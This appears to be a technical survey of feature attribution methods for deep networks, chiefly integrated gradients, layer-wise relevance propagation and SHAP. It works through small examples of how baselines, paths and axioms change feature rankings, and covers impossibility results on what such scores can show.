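# Feature attribution for deep networks: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and the reliability of their rankings

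## What a feature attribution is and what it approximates

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine learning model. They give each feature of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence or a measurement in a patient's test results, a score that represents its influence on the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, for example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) scored the pixels of a retinal photograph for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores concentrated on a few spots that appear to be lesions.

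People who use attributions mostly look at the order of the features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools. Twenty-one relied above all on the set of top features, usually the first five or ten, and 18 also paid close attention to the order within that set. Twenty-four thought the numerical scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Because users usually rely on the ranking, a small error in the scores matters a great deal if it swaps two features near the top.

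### The network as a function

In attribution, a neural network is a function f that takes n numbers x₁, …, xₙ and returns one number. A classifier has one output per class, so the user picks one. That output may be a logit, the raw score for the class, or a probability, which softmax computes from all the logits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score, since the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of the others fall.

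The gradient of f at an input is the list of its slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all n slopes, however large n is, which explains much of the appeal of gradients.

Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network computes one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A set of inputs over which this holds is a linear region, and *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) matches each region to a pattern of active ReLUs. The gradient in a region consists of the weights of that sum, so it describes the network exactly within the region but doesn't show where the region ends. *Locally Linear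 Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the number of regions in trained networks typically grows as a power of the number of ReLUs, with the number of input features as the exponent, so an image classifier has too many regions to list.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a network small enough to work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

For positive inputs, the function returns x₁ − x₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. At the input (3, 1), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, −1).

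### Two ways to score a feature

An attribution compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or a vector of zeros in place of a word. With the baseline (0, 0), the small network's output rises from 0 to 1, and the scores divide this rise of 1 among the features. The choice of baseline can change the scores even when the size of the rise stays the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the output rises from 0 to 1 whether the baseline is (0, 0) or (1, 0). Integrated gradients (IG), which averages gradients between baseline and input, splits the credit evenly for the first baseline but gives it all to x₂ for the second, because only x₂ has changed.

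The most direct score is the leave-one-out score, which is the network's original output minus its output when one feature is set to its baseline value. In the small network, removing x₁ takes the output from 1 to f(0, 1) = 0, a score of 1. Removing x₂ raises the output from 1 to f(3, 0) = 2, a score of −1. These scores are actual changes in the output, but each feature requires an extra run. For language models, *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the score as the fall in the log-probability of a response when one source is removed from the prompt. Scoring every source takes one run for the full prompt and one more for each source. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the output after each single deletion, with a number of runs that depends on the tolerated error and not on the length of the prompt. The guarantee holds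 only if the model's response to partial deletions is smooth in a sense that the paper defines.

Gradient × input is an alternative that takes little compute. It multiplies each feature's value by its slope, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which gives (3, −1) in the small network. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order Taylor approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The approximation extends the slope at the input in a straight line to zero. Multiplying by the input also changes what the score means, as a linear example from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The slopes rank the second investment far higher because each extra unit of money invested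 there adds more to the predicted capital. But if the investor has 100,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, and the order reverses because most of the predicted capital comes from the first investment.

In a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient × input and leave-one-out agree exactly. In the small network they do not:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Gradient × input | Leave-one-out |
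|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 3, −1 | 1, −1 |
| (3, 1.5) | 0.5 | 3, −1.5 | 0.5, −1.5 |
| (1.5, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −0.5 |

At (3, 1.5), gradient × input ranks x₁ first by absolute score and leave-one-out ranks x₂ first. Gradient × input overstates the effect of x₁ because it assumes the slope of 1 holds all the way to x₁ = 0, when in fact the output reaches zero before then and lowering x₁ further has no effect. Ancona and colleagues write the leave-one-out score as xᵢ times the average slope as feature i alone moves from zero to its actual value. Gradient × input replaces that average with the slope at the actual value. Faithfulness is how well scores match what the network does when features change, and here gradient × input is unfaithful enough to get the order wrong.

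### Properties of the scores

Completeness means that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. At (3, 1) the target is 1 and gradient × input adds up to 2, so its completeness gap is 1. The cause is the constant −1 inside the network, a bias, which influences the output but is not a feature. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that a ReLU network without biases has no such gap. Scaling the input of such a network by k scales the output by k, so f(kx) = k·f(x), and differentiating both sides with respect to k at k = 1 gives Σxᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x). (Sarpong and Commey state that gradient × input is complete only for linear functions, which is too narrow.)

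Attribution scores can sum to the correct total even when individual scores don't match the effect of removing each feature. Without its bias, the small network outputs 2 at (3, 1), and gradient × input gives scores of (3, −1), which sum to 2. But removing x₁ lowers the output by 2, not 3. Leave-one-out scores measure the effect of removing each feature, but they need not sum to the total. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), both scores are 1, so their sum is twice the output. For max(x₁, x₂) at the same point, both scores are 0 because removing either feature leaves the maximum unchanged. Images contain a lot of this kind of redundancy. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a bicycle is still recognisable with any one pixel missing, but not without a wheel.

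Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. They compare the small network with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which subtracts the 1 earlier and returns the same output for every input. Gradients depend only on the function, so gradient × input is (3, −1) for both. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers, can give the two networks different attributions. With a rule that ignores biases when it splits the score, it yields (1.5, −0.5) for the original and (2, −1) for the rewritten network. Both pairs add up to 1, so completeness alone would not reveal the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues object on practical grounds that training can arrive at either set of weights depending on the initialisation, which should not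 affect an explanation of the output. This objection has less force for someone who wants to know how one particular network computes its output.

Rank correlation and top-k overlap both measure how similar two rankings are. Rank correlation runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's positions in the two rankings. If one method orders five features A, B, C, D, E and another orders them B, A, C, D, E, the rank correlation is 0.9. Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the share of the k highest-ranked features that both rankings contain. For the same two orders, it is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. With many features, rank correlation can hide the changes that a reader cares about. For example, reversing the order of the top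 five among 1,000 features leaves it above 0.999999.

The ranking also depends on whether features are ordered by signed or absolute score. At (3, 1.5) in the table, the two methods give the same ranking by signed score, with x₁ first, but different rankings by absolute score.

### When the slope is zero

The weakness of a local slope is easiest to see with a single feature. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output is 0 at the baseline, where ReLU(1) = 1, and 1 at the input, where ReLU(−1) = 0. It rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then stays level, a flattening known as saturation. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so gradient × input gives the feature an attribution of 0, even though it caused the entire rise in output. At x = 0.9, the same method gives 0.9, which is exactly right.

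Srinivas and Fleuret read the example differently. The function has two constants, and their method credits the entire output of 1 to the outer one because the input no longer affects the output at x = 2. Both readings are coherent, since one describes the effect of moving from 0 to 2 and the other describes the effect of a small move from 2. Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no list of input scores can both be complete and depend only on the linear function for the region containing the input. A linear function of n features has n slopes and a constant, but there are only n scores.

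Saturation is common outside toy examples. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) took thirty random photographs, scaled each from black up to full brightness, and tracked the top class score of Inception, an image classifier. For most of the photographs, the score had levelled off by 20 per cent of full intensity. The activations of intermediate layers flattened as well, so softmax, which squeezes every score below 1, cannot be the only cause. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) studied saturation in a sequence-processing network whose weights the researchers had set by hand, so that they knew how it worked and could control the saturation. Near full saturation, gradient × input gave every symbol in the sequence a score of zero, while IG performed much better.

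### From saliency maps to language models

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability, and already noted that this gradient vanishes where the probability is flat. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to deep image networks. They aimed to rank pixels by their influence, and displayed the absolute values of the gradients as a "saliency map". Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG in 2017. Researchers have since applied both to language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses a variant of LRP to trace a model's preference for a wrong word back to the prompt, and *Scaling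 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies IG with a mask symbol as the baseline. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, still describe gradients as substitutes for intervening on a model that take little compute but are sometimes unreliable.

### Three approximations

Gradient × input uses the gradient at the input to approximate how much the output changes when a feature goes from zero to its actual value. The approximation is exact if the input stays within one linear region of the network throughout that change, but the error can be arbitrarily large if it crosses a boundary between regions. More computation does not reduce the error, because the method uses the gradient at only one point.

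IG averages the slope over many points, approximating an integral with a finite sum. In the saturation example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the correct score of 1. Five evenly spaced samples, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, have a slope of 1 twice and 0 three times, so the average is 0.4 and the score is 0.8. This error appears as a completeness gap, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.

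LRP replaces the whole function with a propagation rule applied layer by layer. Each neuron has a share of the output score, called its relevance, and the rule fixes how that relevance passes to the neurons that feed it. LRP never compares the outputs for two inputs. Bach and colleagues define the method by constraints, chiefly that the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next, and they acknowledge that different solutions can meet them. The user therefore has to choose a rule, and two rules can rank the same features differently. If both rules preserve the total, both have a completeness gap of zero, so finding out which ranking is more faithful requires further runs of the network with altered features.

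## Deciding which question the scores must answer

At (3, 1.5), gradient × input and leave-one-out ranked the two features of the small network differently by absolute score. Before asking which ranking is better, a user has to decide what the scores are for. Most uses come down to one of these questions:

- How does the output respond when a feature changes slightly?
- What happens to the output when a feature is removed?
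- How should the difference between the output and the baseline output be divided among the features?

The gradient measures the effect of a small change to a feature, and the leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing it. Complete methods such as IG and SHAP divide an output difference among the features. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature causes. In the small network, adding x₁ = 3 first raises the output from 0 to 2, and x₂ = 1.5 then lowers it to 0.5. In the other order, x₂ changes nothing and x₁ raises the output from 0 to 0.5. The averages are therefore 1.25 for x₁ and −0.75 for x₂.

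| Question, at input (3, 1.5) with baseline (0, 0) | Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Removal | Leave-one-out | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Division of the difference of 0.5 | IG | 1 | −0.5 |
| Division of the difference of 0.5 | SHAP | 1.25 | −0.75 |

By absolute score, the features tie for a small change, x₂ comes first for removal, and x₁ comes first in both divisions. All four rows are computed correctly.

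These questions have definite answers only after the user specifies how small a small change is, or what replaces a removed feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three kinds of replacement: a fixed reference value, values drawn from the data regardless of the other features, and values drawn only from cases that match on the other features. If a medical model uses height and weight, drawing heights regardless of weight creates some very unlikely patients, while drawing them from people of the same weight avoids this. The two kinds of draw generally give the same result only if the features are statistically independent.

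Sarpong and Commey also separate attribution from causal effects in the world. Editing the income field in a loan application shows how the model responds to that field, but not what would happen if the applicant earned more, since other entries might change too.

### One score, opposite behaviours

Scores that divide a model's output among its input features may not show how a small change in one feature would affect that output, though people often read them that way. For example, a rejected loan applicant who sees a large positive score for income may conclude that a slightly higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of methods including IG and SHAP, this inference can be no better than a guess.

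A single feature t is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- f(t) = t
- g(t) = 4t up to t = ½, and 3 − 2t after that

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give t a score of 1 in both. But raising t from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether raising t will raise or lower the output. The leave-one-out score is also 1 for both models, because with one feature it is the same difference between input and baseline outputs. The gradients at the input differ, at 1 for f and −2 for g.

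The sharp bend in g isn't essential. The smooth function 3t − 2t² also goes from 0 to 1, and its slope at t = 1 is −1.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. The baseline may be a distribution of inputs instead of a single input, in which case completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each model. (This is a property of the method. The models themselves can be as non-linear as they like.)

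These properties completely determine the scores for an additive model, h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ), provided the method also gives a score of zero to any feature the function does not depend on, as IG and SHAP do. The score of feature j is then hⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of hⱼ over the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves the one-feature case for a fixed baseline.

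Now suppose that someone uses the scores to test whether a model's output rises when feature j rises a little. Sensitivity is the probability that the test correctly answers yes, taken for the model on which it does worst among those whose output rises. Specificity is the corresponding worst-case probability of a correct no among models whose output falls. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

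A biased coin that lands on yes 70 per cent of the time uses no information about the model, yet it has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. These values reach the bound, so no test based on the scores can do better than a biased coin in the worst case.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the question might concern values of t between 0.9 and 1.1. Second, the model class includes both models that rise near the input and models that fall there, and either kind can take whatever values are needed further away. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces meet this second condition, and so do ReLU networks of modest size. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same near the input as on the way to the baseline.

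The proof builds pairs of models like f and g:

1. Take any model whose output rises with feature j near the input, and write down all its scores.
2. Build an additive model whose output falls with feature j near the input.
3. Away from the input, adjust each term of the additive model until its average over the baseline produces the score from step 1. If part of the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood, the values outside can compensate for it.
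4. The two models now have identical scores, so the test answers yes with the same probability p for both.
5. Sensitivity is at most p because the first model rises. Specificity is at most 1 − p because the second one falls. If the test is right about every rising model with probability at least s, then p is at least s, and specificity is at most 1 − s.

This argument holds for scores of any size, because Step 3 can match a score of 100 as easily as a score of 1. A top-ranked feature is therefore no safer to interpret this way than one in the middle of the ranking.

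Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the gradient identifies whether a sufficiently small change in an input raises or lowers the output. How small the change must be depends on the model. For g, the gradient of −2 at t = 1 correctly indicates that a small reduction in t raises the output. The output peaks at t = ½ and returns to its starting value of 1 at t = ¼, so reducing t by more than ¾ lowers the output.

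### Evidence beyond the worst case

A worst-case theorem does not show how often real models behave like g, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with networks trained on tabular data and on images. In the recourse task, the scores had to indicate whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. In the task of finding spurious features, they had to indicate whether, near the given input, the output depended on a feature. The researchers determined the correct answers by running the networks on changed inputs.

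The comparison included the gradient and two related methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs at points around the input. On tabular data, these three tended to do better than IG and SHAP, which were often close to random guessing. The advantage did not hold for images. Both tasks concern behaviour near the input, which favours local methods. The results for IG and SHAP still matter because the networks were ordinary trained ones, not built to make the scores fail.

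### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem limits what a user can infer from complete and linear scores about a model's behaviour near the input. IG and SHAP are both complete and linear, so the two properties can coexist, but later papers sometimes describe the theorem as a conflict between properties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), whose own theorem concerns correlated features and retraining, says that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey similarly write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

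It also doesn't mean that dividing up an output difference is a mistake. If a hospital's model predicts a stay of 12 days for one patient and 5 for the average patient, a doctor can reasonably ask how much each of the patient's measurements contributes to the 7 extra days. A complete method gives scores that add up to 7, but more than one set of scores can do so. In the small network, IG and SHAP divide the same 0.5 differently, and no further run of the network could show that either is wrong. The choice between them depends on which other rules the user wants the division to follow, such as the axioms behind IG.

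Many LRP rules fall outside the theorem because LRP works on a network's layers and weights, and its scores need not be linear in the function the network computes. But these rules can still give f and g the same score. When a network has one input feature and the rule passes all the relevance back to it, that feature receives the whole output, which is again 1 for both f and g.

The proof also depends on models being free to bend between the input and the baseline, so the scores should be more informative for models that bend less. Taimeskhanov and Garreau make this precise for smooth models with inputs scaled between 0 and 1. If a method is complete and linear and gives zero to features that don't affect the model's output, its scores equal the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes in the model also cause only proportionally small changes in the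 scores, the remainder is at most LnM/2 in size, where n is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how sensitive the scores are to changes in the model. For a linear model, M is zero and the scores give the slopes exactly. The bound is much less useful for image classifiers, where n is in the thousands. It is also of little use for ReLU networks, because M grows as a smooth approximation to their kinks becomes more accurate.

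Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and the zero-score requirement are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity. They build attributions from the simplest functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and add these up to represent a whole model. The user then has to choose the scores for a single box, and that choice again determines which question the attribution answers.

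### Informative explanations need simple models

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to gradients. It considers a user who knows the model's function class and sees its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it then rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs, however large the sample has to be.

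By this standard, gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and even for linear functions with tiny wiggles added. This is because changing a function in a small region around the input can give it any slope there without affecting its values on the sample. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such trees can fit any finite sample with leaves too small to affect the SHAP scores at the input. Collecting explanations for any finite number of inputs doesn't help.

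The gradient still succeeds for sufficiently small changes, but without a limit on how quickly the slope can vary, a user doesn't know how small a change has to be. Such a limit makes gradients informative. For example, if the slope at the input is 2 and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, it stays positive for any change below 0.2, so raising the feature by 0.1 is certain to raise the output. SHAP likewise becomes informative for trees of limited depth. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an explanation together with information about how simple or stable the model is.

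Günther and colleagues apply a strict standard, counting only what a user can rule out with certainty. Trained networks are also much less arbitrary than differentiable functions in general. Their results cover tabular data, and they accept that explanations remain useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code. The practical problem arises when someone relies on an explanation to predict how a model will treat another case.

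A complete and linear method comes with a guarantee for one version of the removal question. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP scores of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can go wrong even when a feature scores exactly zero on all the data. In the counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane. SHAP mixes the coordinates of different points, so it also evaluates the model off the ring. The model's values there can bring the feature's scores on the ring to zero, even though the output still depends on the feature.

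Shuffling each column of the data table independently before computing the scores fixes this, because the test cases then include those mixed points. A small average score then justifies discarding the feature, and this guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual algorithm for approximating SHAP. The guarantee concerns a feature's use across the whole dataset, so a loan applicant can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower one number.

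### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then running the model on the inputs relevant to it. Running the function g once more, at t = 1.1, returns 0.8 and shows whether increasing t by 0.1 would help. The leave-one-out score likewise tests the effect of removal directly.

A question about a whole range of changes takes more runs. Suppose a user wants to know whether every increase of up to 0.1 raises the output. If the output falls for at least a tenth of that range, the probability that 29 randomly chosen increases miss every failure is at most 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Failures across a smaller share of the range could still be missed, so the user has to decide what share is acceptable.

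The number of runs grows rapidly when several features change together, because the runs have to cover every combination of values. Trying ten values of one feature takes ten runs, but trying every combination of ten values for four features takes 10,000. That many runs is practical for a small tabular model but takes a lot of compute for a large language model. For an image with thousands of pixels, a user might rank the features by gradient and test only those near the top.

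Another option is to train the scores for the task itself, as Arora and colleagues do for the internal components of language models. Their method learns an order in which to keep components so that the model loses as little as possible on a measure the user chooses. The remaining components are set to their values from a different input. Arora and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because only the order of the scores matters and their total isn't fixed. They also present the method as the kind Bilodeau and colleagues called for, one that optimises the task directly. The resulting order answers a version of the removal question, and it depends on the chosen measure and on the inputs that supply the replacement values.

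## Integrated gradients: choosing the baseline and the path

The IG score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the factor in front of it is the feature's total change.

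In the small network at (3, 1.5), with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (3t, 1.5t), and the output there is ReLU(1.5t − 1). The output stays at zero until t = ⅔. Over the last third of the line the gradient is (1, −1), so its average over the whole line is (⅓, −⅓). Multiplying these averages by the input changes of 3 and 1.5 gives scores of 1 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 0.5.

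Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) be the output at the point x′ + t(x − x′). By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the IG scores sum to g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

Completeness also explains why IG handles the saturation example correctly. The example has only one feature, so IG must assign it the output's entire rise of 1, whereas gradient × input assigned it 0.

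The derivation requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the line. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the whole line lies on the kink at x₁ = x₂. Software still returns a number there. Most frameworks set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so the scores are (0, 1) if the programmer writes the function as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and (1, 0) if they write it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

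Near the kink, the scores exist but are unstable. For the same function, IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1), so a change of 0.01 in each feature reverses the ranking. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that IG scores can change arbitrarily fast with the input in networks with ReLU or max functions. The rate of change is bounded if the gradient itself changes smoothly.

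### The axioms and the uniqueness dispute

Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG by axioms, because they found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. Besides completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and a zero score for any feature the function does not depend on, they require:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero.
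- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal.

IG satisfies all of these, but so do other methods. A path method adds up slope times movement along a curve from baseline to input, and IG uses a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the zero-score requirement, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry, but neither claim holds as stated.

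The claim about path methods borrows a theorem from economics on sharing a project's cost among its participants. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues found that these assumptions don't carry over to neural networks, whose output can fall as a feature rises. Without them, the axioms also allow paths that double back. For example, take the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (0.5, 1), and a path that raises x₁ to 1, raises x₂ to 1, then lowers x₁ to 0.5. The scores are −0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. They add up to the change in output, 0.5, but x₁ gets a negative score even though it ended above its baseline and raising it never lowers the output anywhere on the path.

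Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their inputs. With this axiom, the permitted methods are exactly the averages over monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction only. They prove this by adding a large enough multiple of each feature to make the function increase everywhere, applying the theorem from economics, and then using linearity to subtract what they added. IG uses a single path, and SHAP with a single baseline averages over n! paths, one for each order of the features.

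Lerma and Lucas show that symmetry restricts the path only when two features share the same starting value and the same ending value. A strictly monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has to be straight, but one from (0, 0) to (1, 3) can bend. Their counterexample adds a bend that vanishes whenever the features match. They call this counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line unless another path can be justified.

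*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) shows that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and a requirement about units. The units requirement is that scores must not change when a user converts a feature to different units, such as a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, in the input, the baseline and the model alike. The user can therefore rescale every feature so that its baseline value is 0 and its input value is 1. Symmetry then forces all features to have equal values at each point on the path, so the path is a straight line. It remains straight when the features are converted back to their original units.

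Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise IG by how it splits credit for products of powers. With a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ two thirds of the output of x₁²x₂, because x₁ appears twice among the three factors, while SHAP gives each feature half. Among methods for functions that equal their Taylor series, only IG splits credit this way and extends the rule continuously from polynomials. A user who finds an equal split more sensible has no reason to accept this rule, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. They take the baseline as given in all their results.

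### How the baseline changes the ranking

The function x₁x₂ has an output of 2 at the input (2, 1). Three different baselines have an output of 0, so each leaves the same total of 2 to divide:

| Baseline | IG for x₁ | IG for x₂ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | tie |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | x₂ first |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | x₁ first |

For the baseline (1, 0), the line consists of the points (1 + t, t). The slope with respect to x₁ equals x₂ and averages 0.5, and the slope with respect to x₂ equals x₁ and averages 1.5. Both features change by 1, so these averages are also the scores. For the baseline (0, 1), x₂ does not change, so it scores zero.

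Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attribution scores can be read as shares of the output itself. All three baselines meet this condition, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Sundararajan and colleagues also say the baseline should contain no signal. For example, someone can alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but using it as a baseline would mix traces of the microscope and the alteration into the attribution scores.

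The usual baselines differ in which features they push down the ranking:

- Zero, or a black image. Every black pixel scores zero because it equals the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose dark feathers may be what identifies it. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels, and averaging the scores from the two is a common remedy.
- The mean of the data. A feature at its average value scores zero, so a patient with average blood pressure gets no score for it, however much the model relies on it. The mean may also be unlike any real case.
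- A blurred copy of the input. Blurring hardly changes an area of uniform colour, so such areas score low and edges score high. The middle of a large blackbird stays black.
- Random noise. Two identical pixels can get different scores because the noise at each differs. Averaging over many draws reduces this effect but takes more runs.
- An average over data. The user computes IG against many real examples and averages the scores, which removes the dependence on any one example but also hides disagreement between them.

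For x₁x₂, averaging the scores for the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (1.25, 0.75). This ranks x₁ first, even though x₂ scores three times as high as x₁ with the baseline (1, 0). Using the mean of the two baselines, (0.5, 0.5), as a single baseline gives (1.125, 0.625) instead. These scores add up to 1.75 rather than 2, because the output is 0.25 at the mean baseline and 0 at each of the original two. "The average patient" can therefore refer to either calculation, so a report should specify which one it uses.

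Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, measured how much the baseline matters in a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. They computed IG against five healthy people and tracked the positions of the top 100 variants. The variance in position was 68,400, a standard deviation of about 260 places, compared with about 480 for positions drawn at random. Averaging over observed baselines cut the variance to 21,300, a standard deviation of about 146 places. Since all five baselines were real, healthy people, choosing a realistic baseline is not enough to make the ranking stable.

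The best guide to choosing a baseline is the comparison the user wants to make. A doctor who asks why a model predicts a long hospital stay probably has a typical patient in mind. A vector of zeros does not represent such a patient, since it would include a blood pressure of zero. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as an assumption that should be reported with the scores. If several baselines fit the question equally well, the user can check which parts of the ranking hold for all of them.

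### Shifting the data

A baseline can also change without the user noticing. Kindermans and co-authors proposed a test for this, which adds a constant to the data and adjusts the network to compensate. Suppose pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and we subtract 1 from each. A first-layer neuron that computed w·x + b gives the same result for the shifted image if b increases by the sum of the neuron's weights. The two networks then give the same output for every picture, so a user would expect the same attributions.

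Gradients pass this test, but gradient × input fails it, as does IG if the user keeps a vector of zeros as the baseline. After the shift, that vector represents a white image instead of a black one. For example, subtracting 1 from both features of x₁x₂ turns the input (2, 1) into (1, 0) and the function into (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1). With a baseline of zeros, IG gives (1, 1) before the shift and (1, 0) after it.

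The reply to this criticism is that the baseline should shift with the data. Black is now (−1, −1), and with that baseline the scores are (1, 1) again. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's units requirement covers shifts as well as changes of scale, and IG satisfies it. The scores therefore stay the same if the user shifts or rescales the input and baseline and adjusts the model to match.

This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but users can still choose the wrong baseline by mistake. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before passing an image to the network. A vector of zeros at that stage is a uniform image of the average colour, though the user may believe it is black. It is safer to specify the baseline as an image and preprocess it in the same way as the input.

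### How the path changes the ranking

Even with a fixed baseline, the path can decide the order. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1:

| Path | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 1 | 0 |
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

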